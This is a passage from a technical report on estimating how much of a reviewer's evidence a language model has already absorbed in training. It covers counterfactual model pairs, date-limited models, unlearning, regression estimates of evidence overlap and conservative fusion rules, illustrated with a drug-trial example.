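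training effect = withheld log-odds of the model trained with the evidence − withheld log-odds of the model trained without it

The training effect divided by the evidence strength is the fraction of the trial that the model picked up in training. The second model's answer also gives the log-odds from all the other evidence. Without that number, the reviewer could interpret two answers from one model in several ways. Prompting the first model can't produce the second model's answer, because the trial may already have changed the first model's weights.

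She learns even more if she asks both models both questions.

| Model | Withheld | Supplied | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the trial | 75% | 92.3% | 1.386 |
| Trained with the trial | 92.3% | 98.0% | 1.386 |

The first row shows that the model had already learned from the trial in training and counts it again when it appears in the prompt. From the second row alone, the trial looks new to the model. The correct conclusion is 92.3%.

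The training effect covers only what the model learned from this particular trial. Suppose both models also learned about the clinic's earlier trial, which used the same flawed questionnaire, so that the new trial should add only 0.73 instead of 1.386. An ideal model trained on the new trial then has a training effect of 0.73, or 53% of the trial's strength, yet its answer already fully reflects the trial. The other 47% overlaps with the earlier trial. The reviewer can detect this overlap by supplying the new trial to the model that was trained without it. If that model also shifts by only 0.73, the reviewer has nothing left to add to the other model's report.

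### Four hundred models for each set of texts

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, made this kind of comparison with small models. They measured how much better a model predicts a document if the document was in its training data:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here x is the document, S is a random selection of training documents, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M is the model's accuracy on x, the share of tokens it predicts correctly from the preceding ones. E is the average over many selections and training runs.

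The team took about two million documents from each of three collections (news, general web pages and Wikipedia) and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. This let the team score every document in a collection with the same 400 models. Training a separate pair of models for each document would have taken far too much compute.

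Zhang and colleagues also needed many models because training involves randomness. They say this noise is too large for a single pair of models whose training data differ by one document to be useful. When they ranked the documents with separate groups of models, small groups produced different rankings, and the rankings agreed closely only with about 96 models in each group. A reviewer with only one pair of models would face the same noise.

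The scores were highest for unusual text. An announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, a news story about a suspended student 0.28, and a stock-market notice written from a template 0.04. Some very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them couldn't predict them well.

Among roughly 38,000 news documents that had near-duplicates, scores also tended to fall as the number of duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). A model trained without one copy had probably been trained on another. The abstract of a famous trial could therefore score close to zero even though every model had learned the result.

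To measure overlap, a developer would have to leave out every text that passes on the trial's result, including press releases and editorials. It isn't always clear which texts to leave out. A guideline based on this trial and three others would reveal the result if kept, but removing it would also remove some of the evidence from the other three.

Zhang and colleagues also measured *counterfactual influence*, the effect of one training document on the model's accuracy on a different text. Replacing accuracy with the log-odds of the reviewer's hypothesis in the same formula gives the training effect of a single document. They found that most texts outside the training data were hardly affected by any single document. Strong influence usually required similar wording. Influence was 0.38 between two copies of an article at different web addresses, but only 0.04 between two reports of a turkey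 recall, one much more detailed than the other.

These results provide little evidence about whether a model would use a trial to judge a drug. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, which reproduces the exact text, from content memorisation, which can reproduce a fact in other words, and overlap depends on content. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would show influence between texts with no wording in common, but their models had only 112 million parameters and were trained on the same data 60 times.

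Among the studies discussed here, the experiment by Banaei and colleagues comes closest to repeating this design at a larger scale. They inserted thousands of documents into OLMo 2's training but used few models, so their experiment estimates the average effect of an exposure better than the effect of a particular document. They measured the probability of the inserted text, not the model's answers to questions about it.

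### An earlier version of the model

The easiest substitute for the missing model is an earlier release from the same developer, with a training cutoff before any news of the trial. Suppose it gives a withheld answer of 60%, and the current version gives 92.3%. The difference is 2.08 in log-odds, 1.5 times the trial's full strength, so the trial can't be the only cause. The current version's training data may also cover a second study or the drug's approval. The current version may also be larger, or its developer may have trained it to give less cautious probabilities.

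The reviewer can estimate some of these other changes by asking both versions about similar drugs for which nothing new appeared between the two cutoffs. If the log-odds for those drugs rose by 0.69 on average, she subtracts 0.69 from 2.08 and gets 1.39 for the trial's strength. Economists call this method difference in differences. It removes a change that affects all the drugs equally, but not the effect of a second study on the drug being tested. The comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on questions from late 2024 included a similar check.

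An earlier version may also react differently to evidence in the prompt, so its shift can't simply be used as the expected shift for the current version.

### Models trained only up to a date

Finance researchers have built series of models for this kind of comparison, so that they can test trading methods on old news without using a model trained on text about what happened next. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT using only text that was available at each point in time. The same team's follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), added instruction-following versions with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024.

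Two later series have a version for each year from 2013 to 2024. Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each for *DatedGPT* (2026). Kelly, Schwab and colleagues used up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of web text in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026).

Consecutive versions in such a series share a design, so they are easier to compare than two commercial releases. But they still differ by a whole year of text, including everything else published about the drug. Kelly and colleagues fed the text to their model in date order and saved a copy at the end of each year, so later versions have also had more training. Yan and colleagues avoided this by training every version from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. Even so, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text where guessing would score 25%, their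 base models' score rose from 48.8% for the 2013 version to 54.6% for the 2024 version.

The date limit also affects how a model interprets words. *NoLBERT* (2025) gives the example of "running a program", which meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. A version with an earlier limit might give a different answer about a drug because it interprets the question differently.

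#### Do later facts leak in?

A misdated document can bring later information into the training data. He et al. mention old printed material that was misdated when it was scanned. Web pages have a similar problem, because a collection may record when a page was downloaded instead of when it was written. Yan et al. point out that this is harmless for a strict cutoff, since a page downloaded in 2015 can't contain news from 2016. But it also means that a version with a cutoff shortly after the trial's publication may not have been trained on the trial.

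The examples that teach a model to follow instructions can also leak information, because recent models often write them. To prevent this, He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check each example and kept only those it rated, with full confidence, as needing no knowledge from after 1999. Yan and colleagues had a recent model turn documents from each year into questions and answers, then used a script to reject any with words not found in the source document, apart from common words such as pronouns and conjunctions.

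To check for leaks, He and colleagues asked each version to complete sentences about six major events, such as the Enron scandal and the SARS outbreak. The versions were right in 76 of 80 cases when the event came before their cutoff and in none of 76 cases when it came after. They also never named a future US president correctly. Widespread leakage would probably have produced some correct answers. But the test covers only very famous events, so it could miss a few misdated pages about a drug trial that affect an answer about the drug.

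Yan and colleagues checked the cutoffs less directly, by measuring how well each version predicted company headlines from every quarter between 2013 and 2024. The 2020 version's predictions got steadily worse for headlines after its cutoff, and the other versions showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the cutoffs work in general, although an average over many headlines could hide a few leaks.

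#### What difference did the later text make?

Yan and colleagues then had model versions with and without later training data label the same 61,290 items of company news from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the company's stock. In one run, the previous year's version labelled each year's news, and in the other, the 2024 version labelled all of it. For the instruction-following models, a label one standard deviation more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher in the first run and 0.330 points higher in the second.

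They also tested whether the difference between the two labels predicted returns after controlling for the older version's label. It did, by 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation, and they attribute this to knowledge of later events. That may be partly right, but the test would probably give a positive result even without such knowledge. A second model's label can improve a noisy first label, just as a second doctor's independent reading of a blurry X-ray improves the diagnosis even though neither doctor has seen the biopsy. Training two models with the same cutoff but different random starting points would show how much of the 0.264 comes from combining two noisy labels.

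Kelly and colleagues got a different result with their own models. They chose stocks from 2014 to May 2020 using embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. The yearly versions did about as well as the final version, which had also been trained on later text, and after fine-tuning they did better. Yet when Yan and colleagues asked models from the same series for labels, the final version did better than the yearly ones. The periods and methods both differ, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, a reviewer who wants to know how training affected a stated probability should measure that effect directly.

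Comparing a date-limited model with an ordinary one is riskier. In a trading test on news from 2007 to 2023, He and colleagues' date-limited model had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.95, while two ordinary models, Qwen-1.5-1.8B and Llama-3.2-3B, reached 1.53 and 1.76. He and colleagues say the gap probably reflects both leakage and differences in ability, since Qwen had seen about 31 times as much text. A third ordinary model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored only 0.38. If its difference from the date-limited model were taken as the effect of later knowledge, the result would imply that this knowledge hurt performance.

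Limited ability is also the main obstacle to using these models for the drug. The DatedGPT models all score about 25% on MMLU, a four-choice test of academic knowledge, which is no better than guessing. The 4-billion-parameter model from Kelly and colleagues averages 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and reasoning, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. If a model can't interpret a clinical trial, its answers don't show what a much stronger model would have said without seeing that trial. Larger date-limited models would help, but *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that every new cutoff requires retraining and a lot of work on the data. Training even a small DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on one A100, a chip used to train AI models.

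### Unlearning

*Unlearning* tries to remove the effect of particular training data from a finished model by training it further. One approach adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. Another trains the model to give a different answer or none. The resulting model keeps its size and most of its abilities, so in principle it is closer to the missing model than an earlier release is. The reviewer would need access to the weights or help from the developer.

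Unlearning can easily remove too little or too much. Suppose a model trained without the trial would have answered 75%. If unlearning lowers the current model's answer from 92.3% only to 85.7%, the reviewer will calculate a training effect of 0.69 when the real one is 1.386. If it also damages what the model knows about the drug's chemistry and the answer falls to 50%, she will calculate 2.485. To tell which error has occurred, she would need to know the 75% figure that unlearning was meant to estimate.

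She could test for collateral damage by asking the model about the drug's chemistry and about similar drugs before and after unlearning. Testing for traces of the trial is harder. A small model trained by O'Neill and colleagues kept traces of facts that it could no longer state. That model lost the facts through ordinary forgetting, and an unlearning method designed to remove them might leave fewer traces. Even so, a model's failure to recall the trial would not prove that unlearning had worked.

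### Checking the withholding test against known answers

None of these substitutes gives the reviewer a reliable training effect for a large commercial model. A laboratory could still use small models to find out how accurate the withholding test is. It would need pairs of models for which it knows exactly which evidence each has seen:

1. The researchers invent 200 drugs and write a trial report for each, with a known evidence strength. They also write a short background text on each drug, which stays in the prompt for every query.
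2. They divide the trials into two halves at random and fine-tune one copy of an open model on each half. Each trial then has one copy that was trained on it and one that was not, and both copies have had the same amount of training.
3. For some trials, the training text is a single report. For others, it includes many rewordings, or commentary that states what the trial implies about the drug.
4. They run the withheld and supplied queries on both copies. The training effect divided by the evidence strength gives the known share. The ordinary test on the copy that was trained on the trial gives the estimated share.
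5. They repeat the experiment with new random divisions, since one pair of models would be too noisy.

The log-odds below are invented examples of possible results for four trials of strength 1.386. In each case, the copy not trained on the trial gives a withheld answer of 1.10.

| Trial | Withheld, trained copy | Supplied, trained copy | Known share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 2.49 | 0 | 0 |
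| B | 1.45 | 2.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 2.21 | 3.18 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| D | 1.10 | 1.52 | 0 | 0.70 |

The test gives the right result for A and B. For C, the model has already learned most of the trial's evidence but counts much of it again, so the test misses more than half of the overlap. For D, the model learned nothing usable from the report in training and reacts weakly to it in the prompt, so the test indicates overlap where there is none.

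The supplied answers from the other copy would also test the matched-control estimate. If that copy shifts by only 0.42 for trial D and by the full 1.386 for trial C, the estimate corrects the share for D but not for C.

With 200 trials, the experiment could measure the average error precisely. If the difference between the estimated and known shares had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average would be about 0.02. It would be more useful to learn how the error depends on the type of training text, and in particular whether commentary affects the error more than the number of copies does.

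Fine-tuning imitates pretraining imperfectly, because the model sees the new facts last and in concentrated form. An invented drug also lacks the related material that surrounds a real one. The pair of OLMo 2 models from Banaei and colleagues would be more realistic. Anyone with access to both could choose inserted documents relevant to a yes-or-no question and run the two queries on each model, without training anything.

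None of the studies discussed here has run such an experiment, though research on unlearning or on tracing answers to training data, which this report covers only in part, may have done so. Lampinen and colleagues came close when they compared facts in the prompt with the same facts learned through fine-tuning, but they counted correct answers and did not estimate overlap. The withholding test's accuracy on evidence from training data is still unknown.

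## Combining the report with the verifier's evidence after the test

After the tests, the reviewer still has to draw a conclusion from the model's report and her own evidence. How she combines them depends on how well the tests measured the absorbed share.

### When the share is well measured

The withholding test is most reliable for evidence that can't have been in the model's training data. Suppose the trial appeared after the training cutoff, nobody had announced its result earlier, and the model responded correctly to an invented trial. Any overlap then comes from related evidence, such as the same clinic's earlier work. The reviewer adds only the part of the trial that the report doesn't already reflect, which is (1 − absorbed share) × evidence strength.

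In the invented results for six wordings, the withheld answers averaged 72% and the absorbed share was 0.40. The unabsorbed part of the trial adds 0.84 in log-odds, which raises 72% to 86%. The interval for the share ran from 0.21 to 0.58, which gives results from 88% down to 82%, a range narrow enough for many decisions.

If the model reacts weakly to all evidence, the verifier should use the corrected share. That share was 0.76 in the earlier example, so she should add 0.24 × 1.386 = 0.33, which makes her conclusion a little higher than the model's supplied answer.

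### When it is not

If the trial may have been in the training data, the reviewer can't tell from the model's two answers how much of the trial the withheld report reflects, as the four-case table showed. She can then report a range. Suppose the withheld report is 92.3%, or odds of 12, and her trial has a likelihood ratio of 4. The correct conclusion is 92.3% if the model had absorbed the whole trial, 96.0% if it had absorbed half, and 98.0% if it had absorbed none.

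The width of the range in log-odds always equals the strength of the evidence, but its width in percentage points depends on the report. The same trial gives a range from 50% to 80% if the withheld report is 50%.

Some decisions are the same across the whole range. Suppose approving a useless drug is four times as bad as rejecting a useful one. Then the committee should approve the drug if the probability that it works is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Both ends of the range are above 80%, so the committee doesn't need to know the absorbed share.

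Suppose the committee is also considering whether to replace its current painkiller with the new drug. Switching wrongly would be 19 times as bad as keeping the old drug unnecessarily, so the threshold is 95%, which lies inside the range. The reviewer can work out what absorbed share of the trial would change the decision. A probability of 95% has log-odds of 2.944, which is 0.459 more than the report's. That difference is 33% of the trial's strength, so the committee should switch only if the model had absorbed less than 67% of the trial. The reviewer only has to judge whether the share is above or below 67%, which is easier than measuring it.

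If the committee insists on a single number, she can weight each end of the range by how likely she thinks it is. Equal weights give 95.1%, barely above the threshold, so the decision would depend on her guess about the weights. A single number would hide that dependence, which the range shows.

The correct conclusion can also lie outside the range. In each of these cases, the withheld report is again 92.3%.

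| Situation | Correct odds | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| The trial is new, and the model has information that raises its likelihood ratio from 4 to 12 | 144 | 99.3% |
| The model wrongly remembers the trial as unfavourable | 102 | 99.0% |
| The model has a notice that the trial's pharmacy swapped the labels | 4 | 80.0% |
| The model counted the trial twice in training, once from the journal and once from a press release | 3 | 75.0% |

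The range accounts only for uncertainty about the absorbed share. It does not widen if the model judges drugs poorly or the reviewer has misjudged the strength of the trial.

### Estimating overlap from past questions

A verifier with records of many similar questions can estimate average overlap without asking the model anything twice. She needs her own probability for each question, the model's probability, and the answer that eventually emerged. The method comes from Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They imagine a person and an AI system that each hold some of the available *cues*, which are separate pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. The *overlap coefficient* is the share of the AI system's cues that the person already holds:

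λ = number of cues that both hold / number of cues that the AI system holds

Nobody can count the cues behind a model's answer. But if the cues are independent given the outcome, and their log-likelihood ratios are normally distributed, λ also equals the slope from regressing the person's log-odds on the AI system's log-odds among questions with the same outcome. This slope is the average rise in the person's log-odds when the AI system's log-odds rise by 1. If the starting odds are not even, the verifier first subtracts their logarithm from both sets of log-odds.

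The drugs that turned out to be useless show why this works, since a high probability for any of them is a mistake. If the reviewer and the model use separate evidence, their mistakes are unrelated. If they rely on the same misleading trials, they make mistakes about the same drugs, and the slope is positive. If we didn't fix the outcome, the slope would be positive even with separate evidence, because two good judges both give higher probabilities to drugs that work.

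The reviewer instead needs the share of her own cues that the model also holds. The covariance formula of Kong and colleagues implies that she can get it by reversing the regression and predicting the model's log-odds from hers. She has to be careful with formulas from other work, though. Amin and colleagues, from the same group, also predict the AI system's signal from the person's, but their slope gives the share of the AI system's cues that the person also holds, because their signals are averages of cues, whereas log-odds are sums.

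#### The best weights

The best way to combine the two reports also depends on how informative each one is. Kong and colleagues measure this by *capability*, written τ, which is the average amount of log-odds that somebody's evidence contributes towards the right answer. With even starting odds, a capability of 1 means being right 76% of the time, and a capability of 2 means being right 84% of the time. The best weights are

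weight on the person's log-odds = (τ_H − τ_A λ) / (τ_H − τ_A λ²)

weight on the AI system's log-odds = τ_H (1 − λ) / (τ_H − τ_A λ²)

where H stands for the human and A for the AI system. If their capabilities are equal, both weights are 1/(1 + λ). With an overlap of 0.5, each report therefore gets a weight of 2/3. For odds of 4 and 12, the combined log-odds are 2/3 × (1.386 + 2.485) = 2.581, or 93.0%. Adding the two in full would give 98.0%.

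Both weights are below 1 because the verifier knows how much evidence the reports share on average, but not which part of each report comes from that shared evidence. With the subtraction rule, she could remove one known item.

The model and the reviewer often have unequal capabilities. Suppose the model has twice the reviewer's capability and shares a quarter of its cues with her, which make up half of hers. The weights are then 0.57 on her log-odds and 0.86 on the model's, and the result is 94.9%. If the model holds all of her cues and others, her weight is 0, the model's is 1, and the result is 92.3%, the lower end of the range.

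#### Overlap from training data

This method can detect overlap that the withholding test misses. A misleading trial raises both probabilities whether it was in the model's prompt or its training data. The regression uses only the probabilities and the outcomes, so it doesn't require removing anything from the model.

However, the outcomes must not be in the training data. A model that had learned which drugs failed would make few mistakes about them, so its mistakes would rarely coincide with the reviewer's, and the overlap would seem small. The best questions are those whose evidence appeared before the training cutoff and whose outcomes appeared after it. Such questions are scarce, and the estimate needs many. With equal capabilities and a true overlap of 0.5, 50 questions give a 95% interval of about ±0.24. Using 300 questions narrows it to about ±0.10, but a hospital committee might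 need decades to collect that many.

The slope can also be positive without shared evidence. If the questions vary in difficulty, the reviewer and the model will both be more confident about the easy ones, so their log-odds will be correlated.

Even a precise average may be far from the overlap for a particular trial. An overlap of 0.5 might mean that the model absorbed half of every trial, or that it absorbed every famous trial completely and no obscure ones. In the second case, a weight based on the average would be wrong for nearly every trial. In Kong and colleagues' main estimates, the overlap between people and two AI models was 0.08 overall, but 0.20 for mathematics, 0.04 for physics and zero for moral reasoning. The reviewer could calculate separate coefficients for famous and obscure trials, but each would need its own set of resolved questions.

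The reviewer would also have to repeat the work for a new model. If AI systems collect cues at random from a fixed pool, a more capable system holds more cues, but the person is expected to hold the same fraction of them, so the expected value of λ doesn't depend on capability. The more capable system does hold a larger share of the *person's* cues, so the reviewer should expect a stronger model to have absorbed more of her evidence. Real models don't fit the random-sampling assumption well. By the same method, λ was 0.127 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.071 for the more capable GPT-4o.

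### What ignoring overlap costs

Advice can't hurt someone who weights it correctly, since she can give useless advice a weight of zero. Amin and colleagues show that for everyone else, the benefit of the advice equals the value of its new information minus the loss from misusing it. If the loss is larger, they would do better without the advice.

Both papers study a misuse they call *correlation neglect*, in which a person counts the same evidence twice. Kong and colleagues calculate when it makes her yes-or-no decisions less accurate than they would be without help. If she adds the AI system's log-odds to hers in full, her accuracy falls when the overlap λ is above 0.5 and the system's capability is below (2λ − 1) times her own. At λ = 0.9, any system with less than 80% of her capability makes her less accurate. A weak system adds too little new evidence to make up for the evidence she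 counts twice.

The loss of accuracy can be small. By their formula, a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone is right 75.1% of the time with a system that has 30% of her capability and an overlap of 0.9. The damage to her stated probabilities can be much greater. Suppose the system has the same cues as she does, so its report always equals hers. Adding the two doubles her log-odds. This never moves her across 50%, so her accuracy doesn't change, but she says 94% when she should say 80%. With the 80% and 95% thresholds above, that error alone could bring the committee close to giving up its current painkiller.

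Giving the report less weight reduces the harm. If the verifier multiplies the system's log-odds by one half, advice can lower her accuracy only when the overlap λ is above 0.75. At an overlap of 0.9, advice then lowers her accuracy only if the system has less than 60% of her capability, compared with 80% at full weight. But she also gains less from a strong system. At an overlap of 0.5, she would do better to follow the system alone once it has 1.41 times her capability, compared with 1.62 times at full weight.

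#### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered a question alone, then read a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B and answered again. The advice raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4% in the 2,199 cases they analysed. People's main error was giving the advice too little weight, rather than double counting. They gave the AI system's log-odds about 0.285 of the weight that the theory recommends. People who worked with GPT-4o reached 85.1% accuracy, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o achieved alone.

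The experiment provides much less evidence about whether people allowed for overlap. Kong and colleagues measured this *overlap awareness* on a scale from 0 (ignoring overlap) to 1 (fully allowing for it), but their two methods gave conflicting results.

| Method | Overlap with GPT-4o | Overlap with Llama-3.1-8B | Overlap awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from people's final answers | 0.478 | 0.365 | 0.315 |
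| Inferred from how often people and the AI system got each question right | 0.071 | 0.127 | 1 |

They conclude that the data identify awareness only weakly, and prefer the lower estimates of overlap because these don't depend on a model of people's behaviour. But those estimates compare success rates across questions, so they may partly reflect which questions were easy for everyone.

Kong and colleagues still reject the idea that people ignored overlap completely, partly because the first method fits 141 times worse if awareness is fixed at zero. However, that method estimates four unknowns from four numbers, which leaves no data to check the fit. A separate statistical test also gives evidence against complete neglect, but the result is only narrowly significant (p = 0.048).

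The disagreement about λ would matter to the reviewer because it affects whether the combined probability exceeds the committee's threshold of 95%. With equal capabilities, her odds of 4 and the model's odds of 12 would combine to give 97.4% if the overlap were 0.071, but 93.2% if it were 0.478.

### Telling a model to count each source once

A verifier might give all the evidence to a language model and tell it not to count any source twice, instead of doing the arithmetic herself. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction of this kind, which told the model to use only the earliest report from each source. Each case had two sources with three reports each. Four commercial models answered 2,976 cases with and without the instruction, and the researchers measured error as the average squared distance from the correct probability.

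When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their error rose by 0.044. They had been almost exactly right without it, and the instruction made them discard four of the six reports. GPT-6 Luna's answers matched the rule in only 165 of the 744 cases, and nearly all of those matches occurred because the rule gave the same answer as the starting probability. Its error still fell by 0.014, from 0.079 to 0.065, because its answers had stayed too close to the starting probability without the instruction, and the instruction tended to move them in the right direction.

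Claude Haiku 5.5 usually followed the instruction, but its error rose by 0.030 when the reports were independent and fell by 0.030 when the reports from each source were copies. A verifier therefore can't tell whether the instruction helps by checking whether the model follows it. Shao and colleagues treat these comparisons between models as descriptive, not as part of their two preregistered main tests, but the increase of 0.044 is far larger than its statistical error.

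They also calculated the error of several rules for somebody who applies them perfectly.

| Correlation between reports from one source | Count every report as independent | Count only the earliest report from each source | Count one majority vote per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 (copies) | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

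Counting only the earliest report does more harm than ignoring the overlap when the correlation is 0.3, and less when it is 0.6. Taking a majority vote within each source protects just as well against copies and does less than half as much harm when the reports are independent. A milder instruction may work even better. When Shao and colleagues told the models that copies add nothing but that different reports from one source may add something, no model's error rose by more than 0.0002 at any correlation.

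Outside such artificial cases, nobody knows the correct probability. But a verifier with resolved questions can ask the model about each one with and without the instruction and compare the Brier scores. The uncertainty of the outcomes adds the same unavoidable error to both scores, so this error cancels on average in the difference between them. She should repeat the comparison if she changes the model or the rest of the prompt.

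### Conservative fusion

Julier and Uhlmann introduced *covariance intersection* in 1997 to combine estimates from sensors whose errors overlap by an unknown amount. It takes a weighted average of the information in two estimates instead of adding the information in full. If neither estimate overstates its own precision, the combined estimate doesn't either, whatever the correlation between the two estimates' errors.

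The corresponding rule for two probabilities is

combined log-odds = *w* × reviewer's log-odds + (1 − *w*) × model's log-odds

with *w* between 0 and 1. If the two reports are copies, the result equals each of them, so nothing counts twice. The starting odds also count only once. This doesn't guarantee a correct probability, since both reports may be wrong, but agreement between them can't raise the result above the higher of the two.

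The drawback is that agreement can't raise the combined estimate even when it should. With equal weights, odds of 4 and 12 combine to 87.4%, which is lower than the model's own report. If the evidence was independent, the correct figure is 98.0%, so the reviewer would put the chance of failure at one in eight when it is one in 49. Engineers usually choose the weight that makes the combined estimate most precise. For a single quantity, that means keeping the more precise estimate and ignoring the other. Covariance intersection is more useful for estimates with several dimensions. If one radar station measures a target's distance well and another measures its direction well, the combined estimate can use both.

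Shao and colleagues mention later rules designed to lose less information. One of them, *split covariance intersection*, separates errors known to be independent from errors whose correlation is unknown, and applies the conservative treatment only to the unknown ones. The reviewer can do the same with her evidence. Suppose her hospital also has unpublished records of patients who took the new drug, with a likelihood ratio of 2. The model can't have absorbed these records, and if they are also independent of the trial and of the model's other evidence, she can count them in full. The odds at the lower end of her range double from 12 to 24, a probability of 96.0%, and those at the upper end double from 48 to 96, or 99.0%. Both ends are now above 95%, so the committee can switch to the new drug without finding out how much of the published trial the model had absorbed.
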